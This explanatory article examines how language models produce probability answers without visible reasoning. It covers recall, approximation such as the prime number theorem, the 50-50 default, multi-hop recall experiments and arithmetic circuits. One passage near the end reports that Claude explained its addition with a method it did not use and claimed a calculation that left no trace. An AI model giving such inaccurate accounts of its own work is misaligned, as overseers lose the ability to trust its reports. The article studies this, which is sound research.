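# How language models answer probability questions without reasoning: recall, approximation and the 50-50 default

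## What it means to answer a probability question without reasoning

A large language model is a program that continues text. People often ask these programs how likely something is, such as a drug causing a side effect or a bill passing. A model can write out its reasoning before it answers, or it can give a number straight away. If it gives only a number, the reader has no reasoning to check and can't tell whether the number is a fact retained from training, an estimate, or little more than a guess.

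Suppose someone asks a model for the probability that a fair 1024-sided die, numbered 1 to 1024, lands on a prime number, and wants only the number in reply. The question comes from the blog post *Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game*, which also presents it as a choice between two bets. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences entry *Number of primes <= 2^n* lists 172 primes up to 1024, so the probability is 172/1024, or about 0.168.

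Anyone with pencil and paper can work out the probability that a random whole number from 1 to 1024 is prime. They cross out 1 and all multiples of the primes up to 31, leaving the primes themselves, then count the remaining numbers and divide by 1024. Those eleven primes are enough because every composite number up to 1024 has a prime factor below 32. The work is easy but long, and a model that answers immediately writes none of it down.

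### One run of the network, or many

Language models handle text in tokens, short strings of characters that are often whole words but can be parts of words or a few digits. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. The tokens pass through a fixed number of layers, and the network produces a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Models write everything this way, including the answer to the die question.

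*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information inside one forward pass can only move up from layer to layer, so a network with L layers can carry out at most L steps that depend on one another. Each layer can do an enormous amount of computation in parallel, but a network with, for example, a hundred layers cannot keep a running tally of 1024 numbers by going through them one at a time, because each step needs the result of the last.

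A model can get around the limit by writing out its reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as "a sequence of intermediate reasoning steps", as opposed to direct prediction. For the die, a model could list the primes in blocks of a hundred, write down a subtotal after each block, add the subtotals and divide. A thousand tokens of reasoning mean a thousand passes, and each pass can use the intermediate results already written down.

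An immediate answer is one given with no chain of thought, visible or hidden. It can still take more than one pass through the network. If "0.168" takes three tokens, the network runs three times, and the later runs can use the digits already written. But the early digits mostly determine the value, so if the model starts with "0.5" when the correct answer is 0.168, later digits can't correct the error.

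### Getting an immediate answer, and checking that it is one

Testers usually get an immediate answer in one of three ways. They can instruct the model to give only the number. They can prefill the reply, which means writing its opening words (such as "Answer:") for the model to continue. Or they can switch reasoning off in the settings, if the model's maker allows it.

With older chat models, it was enough to tell the model to give only its answer, because everything it wrote appeared in the reply. If the reply was only "0.17", the model had not written a chain of thought. Companies now train most of their leading models to reason first. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a format in which special markers enclose the reasoning and the final answer comes after them, so software can easily remove the reasoning before a user sees the reply. OpenAI charges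 developers for reasoning tokens but does not show them. Newer Claude models leave out the reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, and developers who ask for it get a summary. A reply of only "0.168" from one of these models may therefore follow several hundred tokens of counting and correction.

A model told to reply with only a number can still reason at length first, because the instruction applies only to the visible reply. Telling the model not to reason works better, but not reliably. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage reasoning on a given message. However, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that such a line, which Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows, did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning unless the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into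 a reply, was below medium. Prefilling the reply can't prevent reasoning either, because Fable 5.2 returns an error for such requests.

The remaining option is to turn reasoning off, which many models still allow. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow it, but Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not. Google warns that the "minimal" setting on its Gemini models does not guarantee that reasoning is off. Requests made through an intermediate tool may also fail to turn it off. In Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, a request for no reasoning leaves reasoning on in the Fable models and Opus 5.5, according to the documentation page, UK AISI's *Reasoning*. A tester who didn't know this would record reasoned answers as immediate ones.

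It is also a mistake to assume that a model reasoned because its reasoning setting was on. Many current models determine for each request whether to reason, and UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may use no reasoning tokens on prompts they treat as easy, even at high effort. So the prompt's wording and the setting aren't enough to tell whether a model reasoned. The best check is the count of reasoning tokens that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return with each reply, where a count of zero means the model answered without reasoning.

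If a model's reasoning can't be turned off, a tester could set the effort to low and keep only the replies that used zero reasoning tokens. But the sample would then include only questions the model treated as easy. To get immediate answers to a full set of questions, a tester has to use models that can run without reasoning, and those are often not the strongest ones.

### Three routes to a number

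If the count is zero and the reply is a number, the model may have used recall, which means reproducing a number stored from training, such as a known count or a published rate. For the die, recall would require that the figure 172, or the probability itself, appeared in the training text often enough for the model to memorize it.

A model approximates when it gives a number it has not stored. It may apply a formula, do some arithmetic inside the network, or use similar cases from training. For example, a model that has not stored the number of primes up to 1024 could still get close by using the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are up to a given number, or by starting from the better-known count of primes up to 1000.

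A model can also use the 50-50 default, which means answering 50%, or moving its answer towards 50%, because it has no better estimate. For example, a model with no other way to estimate the chance that a die lands on a prime may split the probability evenly between prime and not prime.

A model can combine these routes in one answer. It might recall the count of 172 exactly but only approximate the division, and answer 0.17 or 0.172. It might form a decent estimate and then shift it towards 0.5, answering something like 0.3. Even an answer that looks exact could have come from more than one route. There are 168 primes up to 1000, so a model that recalled that count and treated 1024 as 1000 would answer 0.168, which matches the true answer to three decimal places.

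### What an observer can measure

Nobody directly sees how a model reaches its answer. An observer can collect three kinds of evidence from the outside, and much confusion in this area comes from treating them as one.

The most familiar kind of answer is a stated probability, the number or word a model writes when asked how likely something is. Any model that writes text can give one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) call this "verbalized probability" in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, and count both "61%" and "medium confidence" as examples.

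Next-token probabilities are the weights the network gives to each possible next token. If the network, about to answer the die question, puts a weight of 0.6 on "0.17", 0.3 on "0.14" and 0.1 on "0.5" (treating each number as a single token), the model will most likely print 0.17. The 0.6 is the weight on that reply, not the chance of rolling a prime. To read the weights as probabilities of the event, an observer has to ask differently, for instance by having the model complete "The die landed on a number that is" and comparing the weights on "prime" and "composite".

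A language model assigns probabilities to wordings rather than to claims. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim can be phrased in many ways, each phrasing may get a low probability even if the claim is well supported. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, illustrates the problem with a patient's record. Under one prompt, a model gives 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation". Under a reworded prompt with the same information, it gives 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their total is 0.60 both times. Dixon treats the probability a model states in its answer and the probabilities it assigns to phrases as separate measurements, and does not assume that either one equals the other or the correct probability. A practical obstacle is that some models, including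 GPT-6 Astra, do not return next-token probabilities.

Last, a model can answer through its choices. An observer offers it bets and works out its implied probability, which is the probability that would make its choices rational. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts an event at 60% but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If a $1 stake can win a $2 profit, the bet gains 0.6 × $2 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.80 on average at 60%, so a player who wants money should take it. The bet breaks even at a probability of one third. If the refusal was rational, the model's implied probability is below one third, well under the 60% it stated.

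A mismatch of this kind does not show which number is the better guide to the model. The stated 60% might be a figure of speech, or the refusal might reflect a general habit of turning down bets. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) frames this as a test of whether a nearly rational decision maker could hold the stated probabilities as real beliefs and still act as the model does. If not, the stated probabilities do not drive the model's choices.

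### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is one of two common standards for judging a set of probabilities. It measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model assigns 70% to each of a hundred events and about seventy occur, it is well calibrated at that level.

A model's probabilities are coherent if they are consistent with one another under the rules of probability, whether or not they match the facts. For example, a model is incoherent if it gives 0.17 for "the die lands on a prime" and, when asked separately, 0.75 for "the die lands on a number that is not prime", because the two probabilities should sum to 1 but sum to 0.92.

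Uninformative answers can easily meet either standard. A model that answers 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated on any list of yes-or-no questions where half the correct answers are yes. Its answers about the die are also coherent, since 0.5 and 0.5 sum to 1, but 0.5 is three times the true chance of a prime.

### Why the route matters

People read these numbers as the model's opinion, and sometimes that reading matters a lot. Smolin and Wilder note that evaluators who want to measure deception have to assume something about what the model believes, because a false statement is deceptive only if the speaker believes otherwise. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be well calibrated simply by imitating a well-calibrated person, without sharing that person's beliefs.

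The three routes support different conclusions about the model. If it recalled 0.168, the number is as reliable as its source, and there is little reason to trust the model on a die with 1,500 sides. If it approximated, the same method should work for 1,500 sides with a similar error. If it fell back on 50%, the reply contains no information about primes, and the model might well have given the same figure for multiples of seven. Anyone can look up the correct answer for the die and see that 50% is wrong. For the side effect or the bill, there is often no published answer, and a reply of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that the model had no basis for an estimate.

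## Recalling stored facts, alone and in combination

Few texts discuss 1024-sided dice, so a model is unlikely to have stored the chance of rolling a prime on one. It is more likely to have stored the fact that there are 172 primes up to 1024, which appears in tables of prime counts for powers of two. It would still have to divide 172 by 1024 to get the probability.

A model can also use a fact about a nearby number. For example, it can use the 168 primes up to 1000 and treat the die as having 1000 sides. This works here because the share of primes changes slowly at this size, from 16.8% of the numbers up to 1000 to 12.3% of those up to 10,000. A model that used the 25 primes up to 100 instead would answer 0.25.

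The model can also combine facts. There are 168 primes up to 1000 and four more up to 1024 (1009, 1013, 1019 and 1021). A model can look up both numbers at the same time and add them to get 172. Other questions require it to look things up in order. If a die has as many sides as a kibibyte has bytes, the model has to recall that a kibibyte has 1024 bytes before it can look up the primes. In a single forward pass, the first look-up has to finish early enough for later layers to use the result.

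Models answer the questions people really ask in the same way. When asked how often a drug causes nausea, a model may recall the rate on the drug's label or use the rate for a similar drug, which is less reliable the less alike the two drugs are. If the drug is described only as "the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes", the model has to identify it before recalling the rate. The model can fail to combine these steps even when it knows both facts.

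### Two and three steps in one answer

A typical test question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A reply counts as an immediate answer only if it gives "radon" without first mentioning 86.

In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions like this one correctly, and 34% of three-step questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, got 31% and 7%. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, all the models scored at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4.

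Each type of question in this set has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. The facts in a chain have little to do with each other, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the combination. The set also leaves out phrases that work as another name for the answer to a step. "The 17th US president", for instance, is such a common label for Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday has only one real step. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so missing knowledge does not explain its failures.

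Filler tokens raised the scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 somewhat. These are meaningless text (here, the numbers from 1 to 300) placed between the question and the answer, which gives the network more positions at which to compute without letting it write any reasoning. Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Gemini 3 Pro's answers also may not all have been immediate. Its reasoning can't be turned off, and although the test counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, some reasoning may have gone unreported. But with hidden reasoning, the model should have done far better on the four-step questions.

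Models do better when they only have to recall two numbers and add them. Asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 both gave the correct answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. (This is also, by coincidence, the number of primes up to 1000.) Over a larger set of such sums, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right with filler, and Opus 4.5 got 86% when the prompt repeated the question five times. But when the question asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 36% and 7%. The die question resembles these harder questions if the model starts from 168 and 4, because it must add them before dividing by 1024.

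When a model adds recalled numbers incorrectly, its answer is often close to the correct sum. Gemini 3 Pro's totals for six recalled numbers were within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, and the typical total was 288. A model can therefore recall facts and still give an answer that is only roughly right.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, can follow longer chains. One question is about an airport named after an inventor, and asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The table shows how often Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly as the question identified the airport's city less and less directly. Neither model used any reasoning tokens in any attempt.

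| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "Albert Einstein's birth city" in place of Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Each figure rests on only 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, but broader tests support the same conclusion. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that Astra does much better than earlier models on tasks that need sequential steps, including multi-step look-ups. It estimates that Astra's immediate answers are right half the time on tasks that take a person about 15 to 40 minutes. The same team had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

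Models with downloadable weights still do poorly on questions that chain several facts together. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning off, on questions such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" It counted only questions for which the model could answer each step on its own. The models got 37–64% of two-step questions right, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

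The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every person and place an invented name, so the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen irrelevant chains of facts. The models got every two-step question right and at least 94% of three-step ones. So they can link facts in an immediate answer, and most of the difficulty comes from recalling the facts. Putting the relevant figures in the question should therefore help when someone needs a quick probability from a model.

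### Right answers that needed no combining

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the country is the United States. But a model might answer "United States" without recalling the year, because the phrase often appears near Johansson's name in training text or because it is a common answer to questions about countries.

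To block the first shortcut, Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting point and answer never appeared in the same document. To block the second, they asked each question again with the key information removed, for example by replacing the name with "the person", and dropped the question for any model that still answered correctly. Scores on the resulting set were about a third of those on a similar set without these precautions. They also found that 85% of the questions in an older, widely used test allowed the first shortcut.

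The remaining accuracy depended heavily on the type of fact linking the two steps. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, combined the facts 84.5% of the time when the link was a country, as in a question about the national anthem of someone's country of birth, but only 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the same year, scored 82.6% and 6.7%. Most of the questions had a year as the link, so the overall scores were only 7.6% for GPT-4o and 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An average score for two-step recall therefore reflects the mix of questions as much as the model's ability. With a chain of thought, GPT-4o combined 92.8% of the facts it knew.

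Companies rarely publish their training data, so Yang and colleagues had to estimate what most models had been trained on. They could check this exactly for OLMo 7B, a small model whose training text is fully public. In 110 cases, it learned both single facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing. In 13 of those cases, it also answered the two-step question correctly, even though the starting point and the answer never appeared together in its training text. So even a small model can combine facts it learned separately, though it rarely does.

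These findings are a reason to be cautious about the newer scores. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata, the database behind their questions, directly links the start to the end. The *Jaws* question passes this filter, but a short biography of the film's director, Steven Spielberg, will often contain both the film's title and his year of birth. The January 2026 questions have a better safeguard because they pair facts that few documents would contain together, such as Tesla's age and the periodic table. However, nobody searched the training text to confirm that such documents are rare.

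### Why two known facts may fail to combine

One way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model facts that exist nowhere else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented people with invented spouses and birthplaces. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 8B, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of texts. The training data also contained 450 worked examples of two-step questions about other invented couples, so the models had plenty of practice with the format.

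The models learned the single facts almost perfectly. With a chain of thought, they could also usually combine two of them to say where Russ's spouse was born. When asked to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Llama 3 8B could combine both facts at least some of the time when they appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After being trained on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of two-step questions correctly. It recalled more than 99% of the invented facts but only about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored only about 65% even if it had combined them perfectly.

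Balesni and colleagues tested whether the failure comes from the order in which the layers store the facts. If a model stores the first fact in layer 20 and the second in layer 10, then by the time it has found "Hay" it is already past the layer that stores Hay's birthplace. They trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones. The model still failed to combine them, so the order of storage can't be the whole problem.

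They suspect the problem is how a model stores the middle term. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to output the word "Hay". But looking up Hay's birthplace requires "Hay" as an input, and that look-up may not be able to use the internal pattern that produces the word. A chain of thought avoids the problem because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it as input.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports this with measurements inside Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers took 1,302 facts that the model could recall about who wrote a given work, and decoded its internal states into candidate words. At the end of a phrase like "was written by", the author's name was among the top ten candidates for 78% of the works. When the same fact was the middle step of a question about where the author died, the name made the top ten at most 0.1% of the time.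 Inserting the pattern that the model forms when it processes the author's name raised two-step accuracy from 27% to 39%. This repair helped only the facts it was applied to, and rewriting 120 facts of one kind did not improve results for others of that kind.

A model's ability to combine facts also seems to depend on its training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend without the friend's name. In the best version, the models correctly answered 76% of new two-step questions about people in that group. For everyone else, they correctly answered 1–2% in every version, even when they could recall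 97% of the single facts.

The middle term may explain why this result differs from the Scala result, where the model could combine facts about fictional programmers even though nobody had written those facts together. Llama 3 had presumably read many sentences that mention Scala's creator or release year without first introducing the language, whereas the held-out people of Karmim and colleagues never served as a middle term. Yang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why countries work much better than years. If they are right, an immediate answer about a drug's side effects is more trustworthy when the middle term is a famous drug than when it is an obscure one. However, the largest model in the fictional biographies experiment had only 774 million parameters, so its failure may not carry over to models hundreds of times larger.

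When a model has to add two recalled numbers, it can look them up in parallel, and the addition becomes the step more likely to fail. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, decoded the internal states of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as they answered questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When the model answered correctly, both numbers appeared in its internal states, followed by their sum just before the reply. Wrong answers usually still showed both numbers but not the sum. A model could fail on the die in the same way, by retrieving 172 and 1024 and then getting the division wrong.

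It is less clear why GPT-6 Astra does so much better. One possible reason is that its network is looped, meaning it runs some layers more than once in a forward pass. After the first look-up, the model could then still retrieve a fact stored in an early layer. Nobody has tested this directly, and Astra may simply be a more capable model.

### Signs of a memorised answer

A model can answer a well-known problem that should take many steps without combining any facts, if it has stored the final answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found a clear case in competition mathematics. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer immediately, it still got 80–90% of the problems right on the well-known MATH collection and on past papers of two American school contests, the AMC and the AIME. It did as well on hard problems as on easy ones.

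That flat pattern is stronger evidence of memorisation than the high score. A model that calculates its answers should fail more often as the problems get harder, but there is no reason to expect this of a model that has memorised them. On 907 mostly easy problems from less familiar sources, Opus 4.5 scored 45%, and its accuracy fell steadily with difficulty. Opus 4.5 also rated the problems' difficulty, so the ratings are rough, but they were good enough to show a clear trend on the less familiar problems.

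Common answers can also displace correct ones when a model has memorised nothing in full. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, explain this with Bayes' rule. A model looks for the output that is most probable given the input, and

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common that answer is in general. If the first factor were zero for every answer but one, the second wouldn't matter. Otherwise, a common answer can outweigh one that fits better. Suppose the question requires the number of primes up to 1024, and the first factor is twice as large for 172 as for 168, but 168 is five times as common as a count of primes in the training text. Then 168 is more probable by five to two, and the model's final answer is 0.164 even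 if it divides by 1024 correctly.

McCoy and colleagues found this effect in models from 2023 and 2024. When the models counted the words in a list, their accuracy often jumped if the correct answer was a multiple of ten, which appear in text more often than the numbers around them. GPT-4, for example, counted correctly when the answer was 30 but not when it was 29. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding rule was the same. The effect also appeared in plain recall, where all five models were much better at giving the birthdays of public figures whose names were more probable as text.

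The effect is smaller in later models but still present. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that OpenAI's o1 did better overall than earlier models but still did best, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was common. Because o1 reasons before it replies, this shows that the effect can persist despite a chain of thought, but not how strong it is in an immediate answer.

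*How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1, on 50 standard textbook probability exercises and 20 counterintuitive probability problems. Each model ran with its reasoning mode on and off, making 16 configurations, and each configuration attempted every problem four times. The average score was 0.96 on the standard exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive problems, even though many of the counterintuitive problems need only elementary probability.

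Those averages pool the runs with and without reasoning. Turning reasoning off made little difference on the standard exercises but a much larger one on the counterintuitive problems, where the best score, 0.84, came from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on. Mistral Large 3 was the only model that did not benefit from reasoning. With reasoning off, the models could still have worked through a problem in the visible text, because they had up to 40,000 tokens for each reply. Scores for immediate answers may well be lower.

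Avena and colleagues also retold famous paradoxes as new stories with the same structure. The models solved nearly all of the familiar versions, but their scores on the retold ones were more than 20% lower on average. Configurations with reasoning off had the weakest results. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzles in the new stories, so models may depend on familiar wording more than the measured drop suggests.

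A stored answer can mislead a model on a problem it doesn't fit, as a disguised version of the Monty Hall problem shows. In the classic problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Switching wins two times out of three. In the new version, the doors hide a car and two sheep. The contestant wants one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire, but the host can't tell the two sheep apart. The host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

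Now the contestant should stay. If the first door hides the valuable sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host had a one-in-two chance of doing so. The first door can't hide the ordinary sheep, because the host has just revealed it behind another door. The three doors were equally likely at the start, so the chance that the first door hides the valuable sheep is 1/(1 + 1/2), or two thirds. Several models still gave the classic answer and switched, which wins only one time in three.

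## Approximating an answer that was never stored

A model that never stored the number of primes up to 1024 can still estimate the chance of rolling one, because primes become rarer at a predictable rate as numbers grow. The prime number theorem describes that rate. If π(n) is the number of primes up to n, then for large n

π(n) ≈ n / ln n,

where ln n is the natural logarithm of n, the exponent that turns the constant e (about 2.718) into n. The percentage gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as n grows, but it can be sizeable for a number as small as 1024.

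Dividing both sides by n gives the probability that a random whole number from 1 to n is prime, which is about 1/ln n. For the die, ln 1024 is 6.931, so the estimate is 1/6.931, or 0.144. The true probability is 0.168, so the estimate is 14% too low. An estimate of 0.144 corresponds to about 148 primes from 1 to 1024, but there are 172.

### Why the estimate is low, and a better one

The formula 1/ln n gives the density of primes near n, but the die also covers all the smaller numbers, where primes are more common, so the average density for the whole die is higher than the density at its upper end. Of the 1000 numbers from 501 to 1500, 144 are prime, almost exactly what the formula predicts around 1000. Of the first 100 numbers, 25 are prime.

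Subtracting 1 from the logarithm corrects most of the error. Averaging the density over all the numbers up to n gives a series that begins 1/ln n + 1/(ln n)², and expanding 1/(ln n − 1) gives the same first two terms. For the die, 1/(6.931 − 1) is 0.1686, which corresponds to 172.6 primes, less than half a percent above the true count. Some of that accuracy is luck, since averaging the density exactly would give about 180 primes.

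Both formulas work about as well on a die with 1,500 sides. Of the numbers from 1 to 1,500, 239 are prime, so the true probability is 0.159. The simple formula gives 0.137, again 14% too low, and the corrected one gives 0.158. The simple formula improves slowly as the number of sides grows, and is still about 8% too low for a million sides.

A model could work out the logarithms of many numbers from a few memorised values, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Since 1024 is 2 to the tenth power, its natural logarithm is 10 × 0.693, or 6.93. A model could also treat 1024 as 1000 and triple the natural logarithm of 10 (2.303) to get 6.91. Dividing 1 by these values gives 0.144 and 0.145.

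A model could also get similar values without a formula. Suppose it has stored that 16.8% of the numbers up to 1000 are prime and 12.3% of those up to 10,000. A smooth curve through those two points gives almost 16.8% at 1024, because 1024 is so close to 1000. A cruder method, averaging the two percentages, gives 14.5%. If the training text often included the claim that about one number in seven is prime around 1000, the model might answer 0.143. All three values are plausible replies, and the last two are so close to 1/ln 1024 that a reader can't tell from the number alone which method produced it.

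### Did GPT-4o use the theorem?

*Heuristics when LLMs play a betting game* suggests that GPT-4o approximated an answer it had not stored. The models were prompted to estimate the probability "without thinking" and return only the number. All of them gave close estimates, although most did badly when offered bets. GPT-4o's estimate was near 0.144 at temperature zero, the setting at which the software always picks the most probable next token.

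The post supports its explanation with a derivation that GPT-4o wrote in ChatGPT. The derivation uses the estimate that there are about n/ln n primes up to n, divides 1024 by 6.931 (ln 1024) to get 147.7, and divides that by 1024 to get 0.1442. But it came from a separate prompt, which asked a similar question and allowed some light reasoning. GPT-4o could write down 6.931 and 147.7 and read each one back before the division that used it. It had not written down either number when it gave its immediate answer.

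The derivation shows that GPT-4o could recall the theorem and apply it in writing, but not that the network did the same calculation internally when it answered immediately. The written derivation also multiplies by 1024 and then divides by 1024, which a network that had learned a shortcut wouldn't need to do.

GPT-4o's immediate answer is still some evidence of its method. A model that had recalled 168 or 172 primes and divided correctly would have answered about 0.168, so GPT-4o probably used neither count. The theorem predicts both the 14% error and its direction, but "one in seven" or a careless blend of two known percentages would produce roughly the same answer. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-4o used the theorem, but one estimate for one die can't confirm it.

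### How a network does arithmetic in one pass

Even the shortest of these methods usually needs a little arithmetic that the model doesn't write down. Researchers have studied this mostly in small open models, where they can inspect and alter every part of the network.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied how four such models, chiefly Meta's Llama 3 8B, complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1000 as a single token, so it produces the answer, 158, in one forward pass. To find which components were involved, the researchers ran the model on one problem but replaced a single component's activity with its activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If the answer changed, that component was involved in producing it.

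Nikankin and colleagues found that a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. From about halfway through the 32 layers, individual neurons then raise the probability of certain answers. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range. Others respond to simpler patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron picks out 158, but together they make it the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rough rules with no overall procedure.

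About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce most of the correct answers, and the researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. To test whether the rules affected the answers, they switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. The model still solved many of these problems, partly because several rules apply to each one and the others still favoured the right answer.

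Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its mistakes didn't come from a shortage of rules. But those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. A network that works this way always ranks some number highest, whether the rules agree strongly or barely at all. That may be why a model can return a plausible figure for a calculation it can't really do.

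Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum and another computes its last digit. The estimate is near 92, and the last digit must be 5 because 6 and 9 add up to 15. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When asked how it got 95, Claude describes the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human-written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens in the network, so they might have missed it. The addition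 example is stronger evidence that Claude's explanation can differ from what it did, because the researchers could see how the network got the answer.

Asking GPT-4o is therefore a poor way to find out how it produced 0.144. Its explanation might well cite the prime number theorem whether or not the model had used the theorem, since a textbook would justify the number that way.

### Do other models work the same way?

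Other researchers have also found that models process a number's size separately from its exact digits. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports that the layers that process each token separately mainly approximate the size of a sum, while the attention layers mainly work out properties such as whether it is odd or even. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as a generalised helix. The distance along the helix can give a number's size, and the angle around it can give the remainder after division by, say, 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices, somewhat like turning the hands of a clock.

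Nikankin and colleagues consider such repeating patterns only part of the mechanism, and the size of that part seems to depend on the model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) identified a small set of internal directions that control the answer to a sum. The directions that best fit a repeating pattern accounted for 84% of that control in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 23% in Google's newer Gemma 4 12B. Findings about arithmetic in one family of models may therefore not hold for another, and researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect GPT-4o's internals to see which account fits it.

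Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues also showed that it has the whole result ready before it writes the first digit. The researchers took pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and inserted the internal pattern for one into a run that was about to write the other. They altered only the part of the pattern that doesn't affect the digit being written. The first digit stayed the same, but in 77.6% of cases the second digit changed to match the inserted number. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, behaved the same way. If this also holds for decimals, a model that has written only the "0.1" of 0.168 may already have the 6 and the 8 ready.

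Gemma's results never exceeded 99, and longer calculations may work less well. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models look only one digit ahead when they decide whether to carry. In 147 + 255, for example, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the answer starts with 4 only if the units carry. They do, and the answer is 402, but the units are two places away from the hundreds, so a model that looks one place ahead can't determine the first digit. This shortcut works fairly well for two numbers but fails for longer lists, where carrying is more complicated. It is compatible with the Gemma result because one digit of lookahead is enough for a two-digit answer.

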